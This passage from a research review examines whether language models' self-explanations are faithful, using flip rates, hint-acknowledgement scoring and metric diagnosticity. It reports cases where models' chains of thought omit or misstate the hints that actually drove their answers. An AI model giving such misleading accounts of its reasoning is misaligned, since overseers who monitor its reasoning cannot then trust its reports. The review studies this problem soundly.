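| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 90.9 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 52.8 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
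| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 91.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 92.0 |

The e-SNLI columns need some caution because the two sentences in each prompt may be in the wrong places. In the example prompt that Kalyvas and colleagues print, the paragraph is "An animal is running outside", and the model answers that a statement about a dog chasing a ball follows from it. It doesn't follow, because the animal could be a horse, but the paragraph does follow from the statement. If the real prompts had the same order, the scores are still flip rates, but for an unusual version of the task.

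### Size

Averaged over the three prompts, the flip rate on reviews rises from 4% for the smallest Llama to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On e-SNLI, it rises from 20% to 88% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen.

Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 60 scores:

flip rate = constant + β × log₂(size) + adjustments for dataset, family and prompt

The paper estimates that β, the gain each time the number of parameters doubles, is 11.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.2 to 14.7. It calls the analysis descriptive because the same datasets, families and prompts recur throughout the data. The 60 scores also come from only ten models.

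A constant 12 points per doubling doesn't describe any of the series well. On reviews, Llama gains about 26 points per doubling between 1B and 3B and 31 between 3B and 8B, but nothing between 8B and 70B. Qwen gains very little on e-SNLI after 32B and loses a little on reviews. Some flattening is inevitable because scores can't exceed 100%. If each doubling of size instead doubled the odds of a pass, a weak model would rise from 20% to 33%, but a strong one only from 90% to 95%. That would still predict a clear gain between Llama 8B and 70B on reviews, where there was none. The flattening resembles the plateau that Mayne and colleagues found with their simulatability test.

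Apparent effects of size may also come from differences in training. According to the model information on NVIDIA's site, Meta used pruning, which removes parts of a network, to make the 1B and 3B Llama models, and trained them partly to reproduce the output probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. The 3B and 8B models therefore differ in how they were made as well as in size.

### Family and task

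Under all three prompts, Llama 3B scores higher than Qwen 3B on reviews (44% against 22% at baseline) but lower on e-SNLI (21% against 55% at baseline). The same reversal occurs between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B.

Nothing in the study explains the reversal. One family may have had more training on this kind of sentence pair, or the smaller Llama models may give the same answer to most e-SNLI items, which would make a flip less likely. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the two tasks or the share of "yes" answers, which would help to decide between these explanations.

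The reversal makes the average effects of family and task look small. Except in the last row, the figures in this table are averages over the three prompts:

| Factor | Comparison | Average effect | Largest single effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Smallest to largest model in a family | 68 points | 85 points (Llama, reviews) |
| Family | Qwen against Llama at similar sizes | 9 points in favour of Qwen | 41 points (3B, e-SNLI) |
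| Task | e-SNLI against reviews | 7 points higher on e-SNLI | 39 points (Qwen 1.5B) |
| Prompt | History kept against baseline | 4 points higher with history | 17 points (Llama 8B, reviews) |

The choice of model, which combines size and family, accounts for 85% of the variance in the 60 scores, and the interaction between model and task accounts for 11%. The task alone accounts for about 1%, and the prompt, including all its interactions, accounts for 2%.

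### Prompt

For a given model and task, the highest and lowest scores across the three conditions differ by 9 points on average and by 17 at most. The average scores for the conditions are much closer together, because a condition that helps one model often hurts another. They are 62% for the baseline, 65% with the history kept and 63% with the words first.

Keeping the history raises Llama 8B's flip rate on reviews from 80% to 96% and lowers Qwen 72B's from 94% to 85%, so the two models swap first and fifth place. On e-SNLI, the order of the ten models hardly changes.

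The prompt accounts for only 2% of the variance partly because the models differ so much. Some almost never produce a successful edit, and the largest has about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. Without the four models below 7B, the variance on reviews divides almost equally, with 52% due to the model and 48% to the prompt. The remaining six models have average scores between 74% and 90%, while the three prompts differ by an average of 13 points for the same model. For someone choosing between two capable models for this task, the prompt therefore matters about as much as the model. On e-SNLI, the model still matters much more.

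### Does naming the words first make explanations less faithful?

In Kalyvas and colleagues' results, the words-first condition lowers faithfulness compared with keeping the history, but not compared with the baseline. Its scores are lower than those for keeping the history in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task, higher in 6 and tied in one. They are higher than the baseline scores in 11 of the 20, and their average is about a point higher. The paper's claim that the condition lowers faithfulness is therefore less accurate than the statement in its abstract that the condition "does not consistently improve faithfulness".

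Naming the words first raises the scores of Qwen 3B and 7B on both tasks, by 5 to 17 points, but lowers those of Qwen 14B, 32B and 72B on both. Perhaps the list helps weaker models find something worth changing but keeps stronger models from making useful edits outside it.

The condition also changes what the edits look like. It produces the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations, and the highest share of edits inside the passages people had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that such explanations can look more human without being more faithful, because the prompt has imposed a structure on them. Their data support a weaker claim, that closer agreement with people doesn't guarantee a higher flip rate. In about half of the combinations, the two rise together relative to the baseline.

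### How much of this could be chance?

The flip rates are reported without margins of error, but we can estimate them. DeYoung and colleagues list 200 film reviews in the test set, but the copies described in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "movie_rationales"* have 199. All 30 review scores match a whole number of passes out of 199. For example, 192 / 199 is 0.965 to three decimals. Only about a fifth of three-decimal numbers would match, so it is very unlikely that all 30 do by coincidence.

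With 199 reviews, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 points, and a score of 90% about ±4. The e-SNLI test set has 9,807 pairs, which would give margins of at most ±1 point if the researchers used all of them. Those margins may be too narrow because some pairs share a sentence, so they aren't independent. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions made standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large on three benchmarks.

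The constant total of 199 also suggests that the researchers didn't discard unusable replies. Llama 1B's 3% on reviews may therefore reflect many replies that contained no proper edit, as well as edits that failed.

The two prompts were tested on the same reviews, so the margins of their separate scores aren't enough to judge the difference between them. A paired comparison takes the difference on each item and then averages the differences, which largely cancels out the items' difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier, but that can't be the explanation if both sat the same exam. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable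 in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one.

For tests with only passes and failures, the calculation is short. Let b be the number of items that pass only under the first prompt, c the number that pass only under the second, and n the total. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Items that pass under both prompts, or fail under both, drop out of b and c. Qwen 14B passed on 161 reviews at baseline and on 147 with the words first, a difference of 7 points. These are two invented ways in which that could have happened:

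| | Passed only at baseline (b) | Passed only with words first (c) | Difference with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviews changed | 20 | 6 | 7 ± 5 points |
| Many reviews changed | 45 | 31 | 7 ± 9 points |

In the first case, the prompt probably made a difference, and in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. An unpaired comparison gives ±8 points in both cases. We would need the results for individual reviews, not just the published totals, to know which case is closer to the truth.

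The totals alone are enough to limit the uncertainty in the results for the two models that swapped places. Llama 8B passed on 159 reviews at baseline and on 192 with the history kept. Only 7 reviews failed with the history kept, so at most 7 can have passed only at baseline. Even if all 7 did, the margin of error on the 16.6-point gain would be ±6.3 points. By the same reasoning, Qwen 72B's loss is 9.0 points, with a margin of at most ±6.3. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, but the exact rankings are less certain because Llama 8B leads Llama 70B by only one review with the history kept.

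All models ran at temperature 0, which can make small differences look larger. If a model has a 51% probability of calling an edited review "positive", it always passes at temperature 0, and a slight change of prompt can make it always fail. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends averaging several answers to each question instead.

Testing every pair of models and prompts separately would also produce some differences by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes fitting one statistical model to the item-level results of all the language models instead. This statistical model could include terms for the prompt and for the interaction between prompt and language model.

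### Gaps in the design

The three conditions differ from one another in more than wording, since keeping the history adds content and naming the words adds a step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants of a prompt to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. The 9-point spread therefore measures the effect of procedural changes. Testing several rewordings of each condition would have shown how much of the spread phrasing alone could produce.

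Two families and two tasks are too few to estimate how much families differ in general or to predict the ranking on a third task. Both tasks have two possible answers, and the best models pass more than 90% of the time, so strong models are hard to tell apart. A harder task, such as the school maths problems on which seven other models averaged 10%, might have shown a larger gain between 8B and 70B. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which studies models' explanations when they judge whether two database records describe the same thing, also found that differences depended strongly on the dataset and the model.

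All ten models date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. If 2026 models pass nearly every time on both tasks, size and family can make little difference to the results, and comparing their effects will require a harder test, such as asking for the smallest edit that works.

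## How far does the score depend on the way of measuring?

The same explanations can get scores more than 40 points apart when only the measurement changes. Changing who judges the explanations, or what the model can see during the re-test, has reversed the ranking of some models. The formula that turns the results into a score can also change which of two explanations of the same answer ranks higher.

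### Does the reasoning acknowledge the hint?

In one common test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint has presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should acknowledge that influence. The score is the share of switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges it.

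Somebody has to decide what counts as acknowledging. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic scorers on 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open models. In every case, the model had switched to the hinted answer. All three scorers read the same texts, so any difference between their results comes from the scoring:

- **Patterns:** 38 search patterns look for phrases such as "the professor suggested".
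- **Patterns and panel:** where no pattern matches, three language models vote on whether the text acknowledges the hint.
- **Sonnet judge:** Claude Sonnet 4 reads every text and decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The first figure is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by model supports it but the breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two agree with both breakdowns. They differ by 13 points overall, and the gap depends heavily on the hint:

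| What the hint relies on | Panel | Sonnet judge | Passed by panel only | Passed by Sonnet only | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 2,034 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 650 |
| Data attached to the question (metadata) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 1,531 |
| Information the model shouldn't have (unethical) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 3,232 |
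| How the answer will be graded (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 2,829 |

The gap between the two scorers is 43 points for sycophancy hints and 3 points for grader hints. The scorers disagreed on 19% of the grader-hint cases (543 of 2,829), but the gap is small because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

On sycophancy hints, the two scorers agreed in 56.5% of cases, which is hardly better than chance. If one scorer passes 97.3% of cases at random and the other passes 53.9%, they will agree on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible:

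κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For grader hints it was 0.42.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In one type of response that Young describes, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrives at B. This text passes the search patterns because it mentions the professor. The Sonnet judge fails it because it presents the hint as an aside and the analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and says that the search patterns measure whether the text mentions the hint, while the judge measures whether the text presents the answer as depending on it.

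If faithfulness means accurately reflecting what the answer depended on, the stricter reading seems better. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so an explanation that treats its agreement with the professor as a coincidence is misleading. A mention of the hint might still be enough for someone monitoring the model for outside influence, because it shows them where to look.

Strictness can't explain all the disagreements, though. If the Sonnet judge were only stricter than the panel, it would almost never pass a text that the panel failed. It did so only twice for sycophancy hints, but 722 times across all types of hint. In one of Young's examples, a model says that answer D best fits the "expected format", and the Sonnet judge takes this as a reference to the metadata hint. That looks more like a generous guess than a strict standard. Nobody labelled the texts by hand, so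 we can't tell how many disagreements come from different standards and how many are mistakes.

The choice of scorer also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The two rankings still have a rank correlation of 0.67, and the same model comes last in both.

Whether the larger of two OLMo models scores higher depends on the scorer. In *Lie to Me*, the model with 32 billion parameters scored 81.0% and the one with 7 billion scored 56.9%. The Sonnet judge's scores for the paper's texts match these figures. The panel, scoring the same texts, gave the larger model 71.9% and the smaller one 80.2%.

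### Three figures for DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For a model of the same name, Young obtained 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with the Sonnet judge.

Only the 20-point difference between Young's own two figures comes purely from scoring. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt, a different version of the model and a different set of responses. Young also describes the 39% in one place as the rate for sycophancy hints and elsewhere as a rate for hints in general, which matters because the rates vary so much between types of hint. Chen and colleagues' judge was also a version of Claude Sonnet, so knowing the judge's model family isn't enough. To compare two such figures, a reader would need at least each judge's exact instructions.

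These results concern chains of thought, which models write before they answer. The percentages may not hold for explanations written afterwards, but the same difficulty arises in any test that depends on whether an explanation cites something. Siegel and colleagues check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word, while Matton and colleagues check whether it implies that a concept influenced the answer. An explanation of the bake-sale answer that said the men's wealth was irrelevant would count as mentioning wealth but not as implying that it influenced the answer.

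The flip rate avoids this problem because it only compares answers. However, it depends on how the researchers obtain the second answer.

### What the model can see at the re-test

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested the same edited inputs in a new session and again with the earlier conversation visible to the model. With the conversation visible, Mistral-Small 24B's flip rate on maths problems rose from 0% to 86%, while Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on decisions about people fell from 33% to 9%.

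These were the largest rise and one of the larger falls, but big changes were common. Across seven models and six tasks, the flip rate rose in 25 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 4. The average change in either direction was 21 points. These are the average flip rates for each task:

| Task | New session | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 5% | 54% |
| Income predictions (FolkTexts) | 55% | 78% |
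| Sentence pairs (MGNLI) | 68% | 73% |
| Financial tweets | 79% | 84% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 87% | 79% |
| Decisions about people (DiscrimEval) | 71% | 62% |

The income row leaves out Gemma 2 9B, which produced almost no usable edits for that task. All figures are from the February 2025 preprint. The later revision raised the new-session scores of 0% and 33%, so the sizes of the two extreme changes are uncertain. The directions of these changes are more reliable because they were the same at a higher temperature, where Mistral-Small's score rose from 0.4% to 87% and Llama's fell from 45% to 18%.

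On maths problems, the conversation could help by giving the model the target answer. In one example, a 70B Llama model had to rewrite a problem about the weight of a care package so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and in a new session the model answered 26. With the conversation in view, it could have copied 25 from the request. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues see the effect as a flaw in the models' reasoning, because the earlier conversation should not affect a calculation. It is also a flaw in the re-test, because the model can see the answer it needs to pass.

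The falls are harder to explain. Perhaps some models repeat the first answer that they can see above, even though the input has changed.

Mistral-Small ranks last of the seven models on maths when tested in a new session and first when the conversation is kept. Both scores accurately describe what the model did, but they apply to different situations. Someone who tries the edited problem in the same chat will see the behaviour measured with the conversation kept. If a model tells a loan applicant what would change its decision, and the applicant then submits a new application, the new-session score is the relevant one.

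### Can a test recognise a faithful explanation?

All these scores come from comparing things that models write. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-Consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful, because the tests don't look at how the model works inside. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that different tests gave different results.

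Their alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. The score is high if the same words mattered for both. This uses more information than the final answer alone, but an explanation that draws on the same words as the answer may still be false. For example, a model could rely on the word "building" both to answer a question and to write a false account of why it gave that answer.

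Researchers can check the tests themselves by running them on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by changing the information a model uses to answer questions. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false claim that she is a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

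A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which it does so diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

A test that gave random scores on a fine scale would get 50%. They tried seven tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with four tasks. These are some of the results for checking facts and for counting how many items in a list belong to a category:

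| Test | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
| Cut the reasoning off early | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Reword the reasoning | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55% | 54% | 55% | 47% |
| Simulatability | 1% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Insert a random word | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

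No test was better than chance for both models on every task. Rewording came closest, doing significantly better than chance in five of eight cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on facts, but for Gemma it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the better score.

The scores near zero look much worse than they are. The last two tests have only two or three possible grades, so the faithful and the unfaithful explanation often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A pass-or-fail test that graded at random would score at most 25%, rather than 50%, because if it passes each explanation independently with probability p, the faithful one wins with probability p(1 − p). The word-insertion test probably produces a tie nearly every time, because a random word rarely changes the answer, and when it does, neither prepared explanation would mention the word.

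Ties also explain part of a result from Zaman and Srivastava, who compared pass-or-fail versions of four tests on Qwen with graded versions that measure how far the probability of the answer changes. On facts, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.8% in its pass-or-fail version and 82% in its graded version. A graded score is clearly more useful for comparing two individual explanations, but a pass-or-fail test can still give a meaningful average for a model over many questions, which is how most studies use it.

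We can't infer much about the experiments of Mayne and colleagues from the simulatability scores either. Those experiments tested whether explanations help predict answers to related questions, while this version of simulatability only tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the answer it came with.

The method also depends on the model accepting the false information. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how probable each explanation was under the model, since the faithful one should be more probable if the model had accepted the information. It nearly always was for facts, but it was less than half the time for a task based on analogies between capital cities. Results on that task are therefore little evidence of how well the tests work. The explanations were also mostly prepared texts that stated the false information plainly, and the tests generally did worse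 on explanations that Qwen wrote.

The seven tests did not include the self-consistency check, so these results don't show whether the flip rate can be used to identify faithful explanations. They do weaken the assumption that a test works just because its logic sounds reasonable.

### Two metrics on the same explanations

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to the same self-explanations from four models. On average, about half of the explanations were faithful according to one metric and unfaithful according to the other.

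The first metric averages three scores:

- whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model generates from it;
- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation is rewritten to support another one;
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information once the important words are gone.

The second adapts the self-consistency check of Madsen and colleagues. The model edits its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the original question with the edited explanation in view. It passes if it gives the new answer. Madsen and colleagues edited the input instead, which is a different test. A model that accepts any argument it is shown would always pass the adapted version.

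Some of the disagreement arises because Dhaini and colleagues turned the first metric into a yes-or-no label, counting an explanation as faithful if its score was in the top quarter for that model and dataset. If 75% of explanations passed the second metric, the labels would conflict for at least half of them, even if both metrics ranked the explanations identically. The two metrics also use nearly the same rewriting step, so the cut-off may account for much of the conflict.

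The explanations were also unusual, because when a model had answered wrongly, the researchers asked it for a new explanation that argued for the correct answer. The model didn't reach that answer by itself, so it's unclear what the explanation should be faithful to.

The choice of metric still had practical effects. Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as examples in prompts for new questions. Mistral 7B's accuracy on maths problems was 6 points lower with examples chosen by the first metric than with randomly chosen ones, and 41 points lower with examples chosen by the second. The metric may not have caused all of this, because changing it also changed which questions appeared as examples.

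### When two criteria give opposite verdicts

Two criteria can disagree even if both are calculated perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations for the same model output in opposite orders.

Two of their examples come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to lists of important words. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, x the full text and R the listed words:

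- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(only R). A low value is better, because it means that the listed words are enough to support the answer.
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value is better, because it means that the answer needed the listed words.

Take an invented review, "The plot was not good and the ending was dreadful." A model calls it negative with a probability of 0.95. One explanation lists "dreadful" and the other lists "not". The probabilities below are also invented:

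| Explanation | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here, though not because of measurement error. "Dreadful" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because the word is negative by itself. But deleting it hardly matters, because the plot is still "not good". Deleting "not" leaves a mixed review that calls the plot good, so "not" is the more faithful explanation by comprehensiveness.

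The test that blanks out a model's listed words resembles comprehensiveness, since the model passes only if it can no longer answer without them. A model that listed only "dreadful" would fail because it could still answer with that word blanked out. It would pass if the experimenter instead kept only "dreadful" and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate, but it has to make a definite claim to be accurate, and a list of words doesn't make one. The list could mean that the model needed these words to give its answer or that these words were enough to produce it. On this view, no further experiment can show which criterion is correct in general. Someone has to decide what the explanation is supposed to claim,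 based on how it will be used.

The main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method that divides joint effects equally gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, an applicant relying on the notice would have no reason to check it.

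Dividing the points equally may be a fair measure of how much each factor contributed, but it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know what to correct. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that this objection is decisive, because looking at one factor at a time can also fail. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one has no effect, so neither would appear to matter.

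Their argument covers explanations that score or select parts of the input, such as word lists and redactions. They think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals but don't carry it out. They also consider only criteria that compare a model's outputs for different inputs, so all eight criteria share a behavioural standard of accuracy and differ only in the details. Parcalabescu and Frank question that standard. If a faithful explanation has to describe the model's internal workings, agreeing on whether a word list means "needed" or "enough" won't settle whether the explanation is faithful.

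## Is faithfulness a stable property of a model?

Very small models explain themselves less faithfully than larger ones on most tests, and that difference looks real. Among capable models, nobody has yet shown that faithfulness is a stable property. Their faithfulness rankings change too much from one task or test to another, and the studies so far were too small to tell whether these changes were due to chance.

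### Three answers

Some researchers treat faithfulness as a capacity that models have to different degrees and that tests detect imperfectly. On this view, the same models should score highest on any reasonable test. Siegel and colleagues report "clear scaling trends for faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent link between faithfulness and model size, but every model's explanations helped observers to predict its answers, and this held with other predictors, prompts and baselines.

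Others think the scores largely reflect the prompt, the task and the measurement method. Young found that changing the scorer reorders the models, and Parcalabescu and Frank think the usual tests don't measure faithfulness at all. If the scores depend mostly on the measurement method, changing it should reorder the models even when the task stays the same.

A third answer is that faithfulness is a property of a model in a specified use. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to speak of degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that someone must first decide what an explanation is supposed to claim. On this view, we can't say whether a model is faithful until we specify the use, but once we do, its scores should be stable.

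### What a stable property would require

To show that a questionnaire measures something about a person, psychologists test its reliability, which is how consistent its scores are, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies both criteria to language models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls for similar scores across repeated runs, prompts with the same meaning and different items that target the same trait. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), findings on reliability are mixed and depend on the trait, the test format, the prompt and the model.

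This work is about traits such as personality and values, but the same requirements apply to faithfulness.

Most faithfulness studies took one response per item at or near temperature 0, so they provide little evidence about how much results vary between repeated runs. Average pass rates are probably stable, since random variation between runs should move a pass rate over 500 items by no more than about 4 points either way. The result for a single explanation is much less certain, because a model that passes an item 60% of the time will look faithful on some runs and unfaithful on others.

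In the three experiments that reworded the prompt, average faithfulness scores hardly changed. But faithfulness is a stable property only if rewording also leaves the ranking of models unchanged, and these experiments couldn't test that because each used only one model.

The evidence that faithfulness is stable is weaker across tasks. Four of the tasks that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used have scores for all seven models. The rank correlations between pairs of these tasks, calculated from the revised flip rates, range from −0.36 to 0.85 and average 0.21. Seven models are too few to trust any single correlation, but the average should be higher if models had a strong general capacity for faithfulness.

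How closely models' faithfulness rankings agree across tasks depends heavily on the range of models compared. For the ten models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between film reviews and sentence pairs is 0.68, but it falls to 0.09 for the six models with at least 7 billion parameters. A test can therefore easily separate a 1B model from a 70B one and still be useless for choosing between two good models.

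*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether four models' chains of thought are most faithful in the same languages and subtasks. The correlations between models range from 0.10 to 0.52, which is lower than we would expect if some tasks simply made every model's reasoning more faithful.

**Explanation types and tests.** Madsen and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's explanations were more faithful than Falcon 40B's when the models listed the important words in a review, but less faithful when they blanked those words out. Different tests of the same chain of thought also agree poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic questions, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its metric and older ones.

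Such low correlations don't prove that the tests measure different things, because noise also lowers a correlation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, which can't be expected to correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 even with a perfectly measured outcome. For two imperfect tests, the limit is

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

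If two tests each had a reliability of 0.40, noise would limit the correlation between them to 0.40, and an observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63 without the noise. Researchers would need to know each test's reliability before concluding that the two tests disagree.

A useful faithfulness score should predict a model's behaviour outside the test. If model A has a higher flip rate than model B, reading A's explanations should help people predict A's answers in ordinary use more than reading B's helps them predict B's. Mayne and colleagues measured this kind of benefit, but not whether a model's flip rate predicts how large the benefit is. Doi and colleagues leave this comparison for future work.

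### Can training reveal a common capacity?

If the scores all reflect one capacity, training a model on one type of explanation should also improve the others. Doi and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2 7B and 13B, two instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2.

They had no explanations that they knew to be faithful, so they built some that were more likely to pass. They started from the measure of influence mentioned earlier, the drop in the probability of the model's answer ŷ when a word w is blanked out of the input x:

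I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

The most influential word became the training example. Suppose it was "hate" in "I hate waking up early." The model learned to produce one of three explanations:

- **Feature attribution:** "hate"
- **Redaction:** "I [REDACTED] waking up early."
- **Counterfactual:** "I love waking up early."

To construct each counterfactual, a Tulu model chose a replacement word that would favour the second most probable answer. Doi and colleagues call the constructed explanations pseudo-faithful because they were more likely to pass the test but not certain to. On tweets, the larger model's original counterfactuals passed 34% of the time and the constructed ones 44%.

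The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and sorting news headlines into four topics (AGNews). Each training run used about 50,000 constructed explanations for one task and one explanation type, mixed with 10,000 of Tulu's original training examples to preserve the model's other skills. Doi and colleagues then tested the model on about 5,000 new inputs, counting any change of answer as a pass.

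These are the pass rates for the 13B model, in per cent, before and after training on the same task and explanation type:

| Explanation type | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 14 → 26 | 18 → 30 | 19 → 28 |
| Redaction | 11 → 20 | 32 → 31 | 15 → 27 |
| Counterfactual | 30 → 60 | 24 → 19 | 5 → 42 |

Across both models, the score rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct answers without explanations mostly made little difference or lowered the score, so extra practice at the tasks can't explain the gains.

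Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After learning to name the important word in tweets, the 13B model gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines. Training directly on those tasks raised the scores by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so about half of the benefit transferred. Each score is based on nearly 5,000 items, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Doi and colleagues found no reliable transfer between tasks for redactions or counterfactuals.

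In another experiment, models were trained only to name one word but could name any number in the test. On tweets, the 13B model's pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, and it improved whether it named one word or five. Redactions and counterfactuals didn't improve consistently at every length.

Doi and colleagues report consistent gains when models are trained on one type of explanation and tested on another, which would be the best evidence for a common capacity. But they discarded every response that broke the format or changed more than one word, which left very little data for some comparisons. After learning to list words in tweets, the 13B model produced only 175 usable redactions out of 5,000. For headlines, it produced only one. The evidence is stronger for models trained on redactions or counterfactuals and then asked to list a word, because at least 3,293 responses were usable in each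 case.

### Better self-knowledge or better test performance?

Doi and colleagues looked at the words in explanations that passed the test to check whether the models had merely learned a trick for passing it. After training on tweets, the 13B model named words such as "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines, so it hadn't memorized a list of emotional words.

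That rules out a crude trick, but not a more general one. The training may have taught the model to pick the single word that would matter most to almost any classifier. For example, anyone can guess that "Google" matters for the topic of a headline without knowing how Tulu classifies headlines. Picking such words is a useful skill that would transfer between tasks without being self-knowledge.

To help separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about important words, researchers could train the 7B model on the words that influenced the 13B model, and vice versa. If the other model's words worked as well as the model's own, the gain would come from general knowledge. Better results with a model's own words, especially on inputs where the two models disagreed, would be evidence of self-knowledge.

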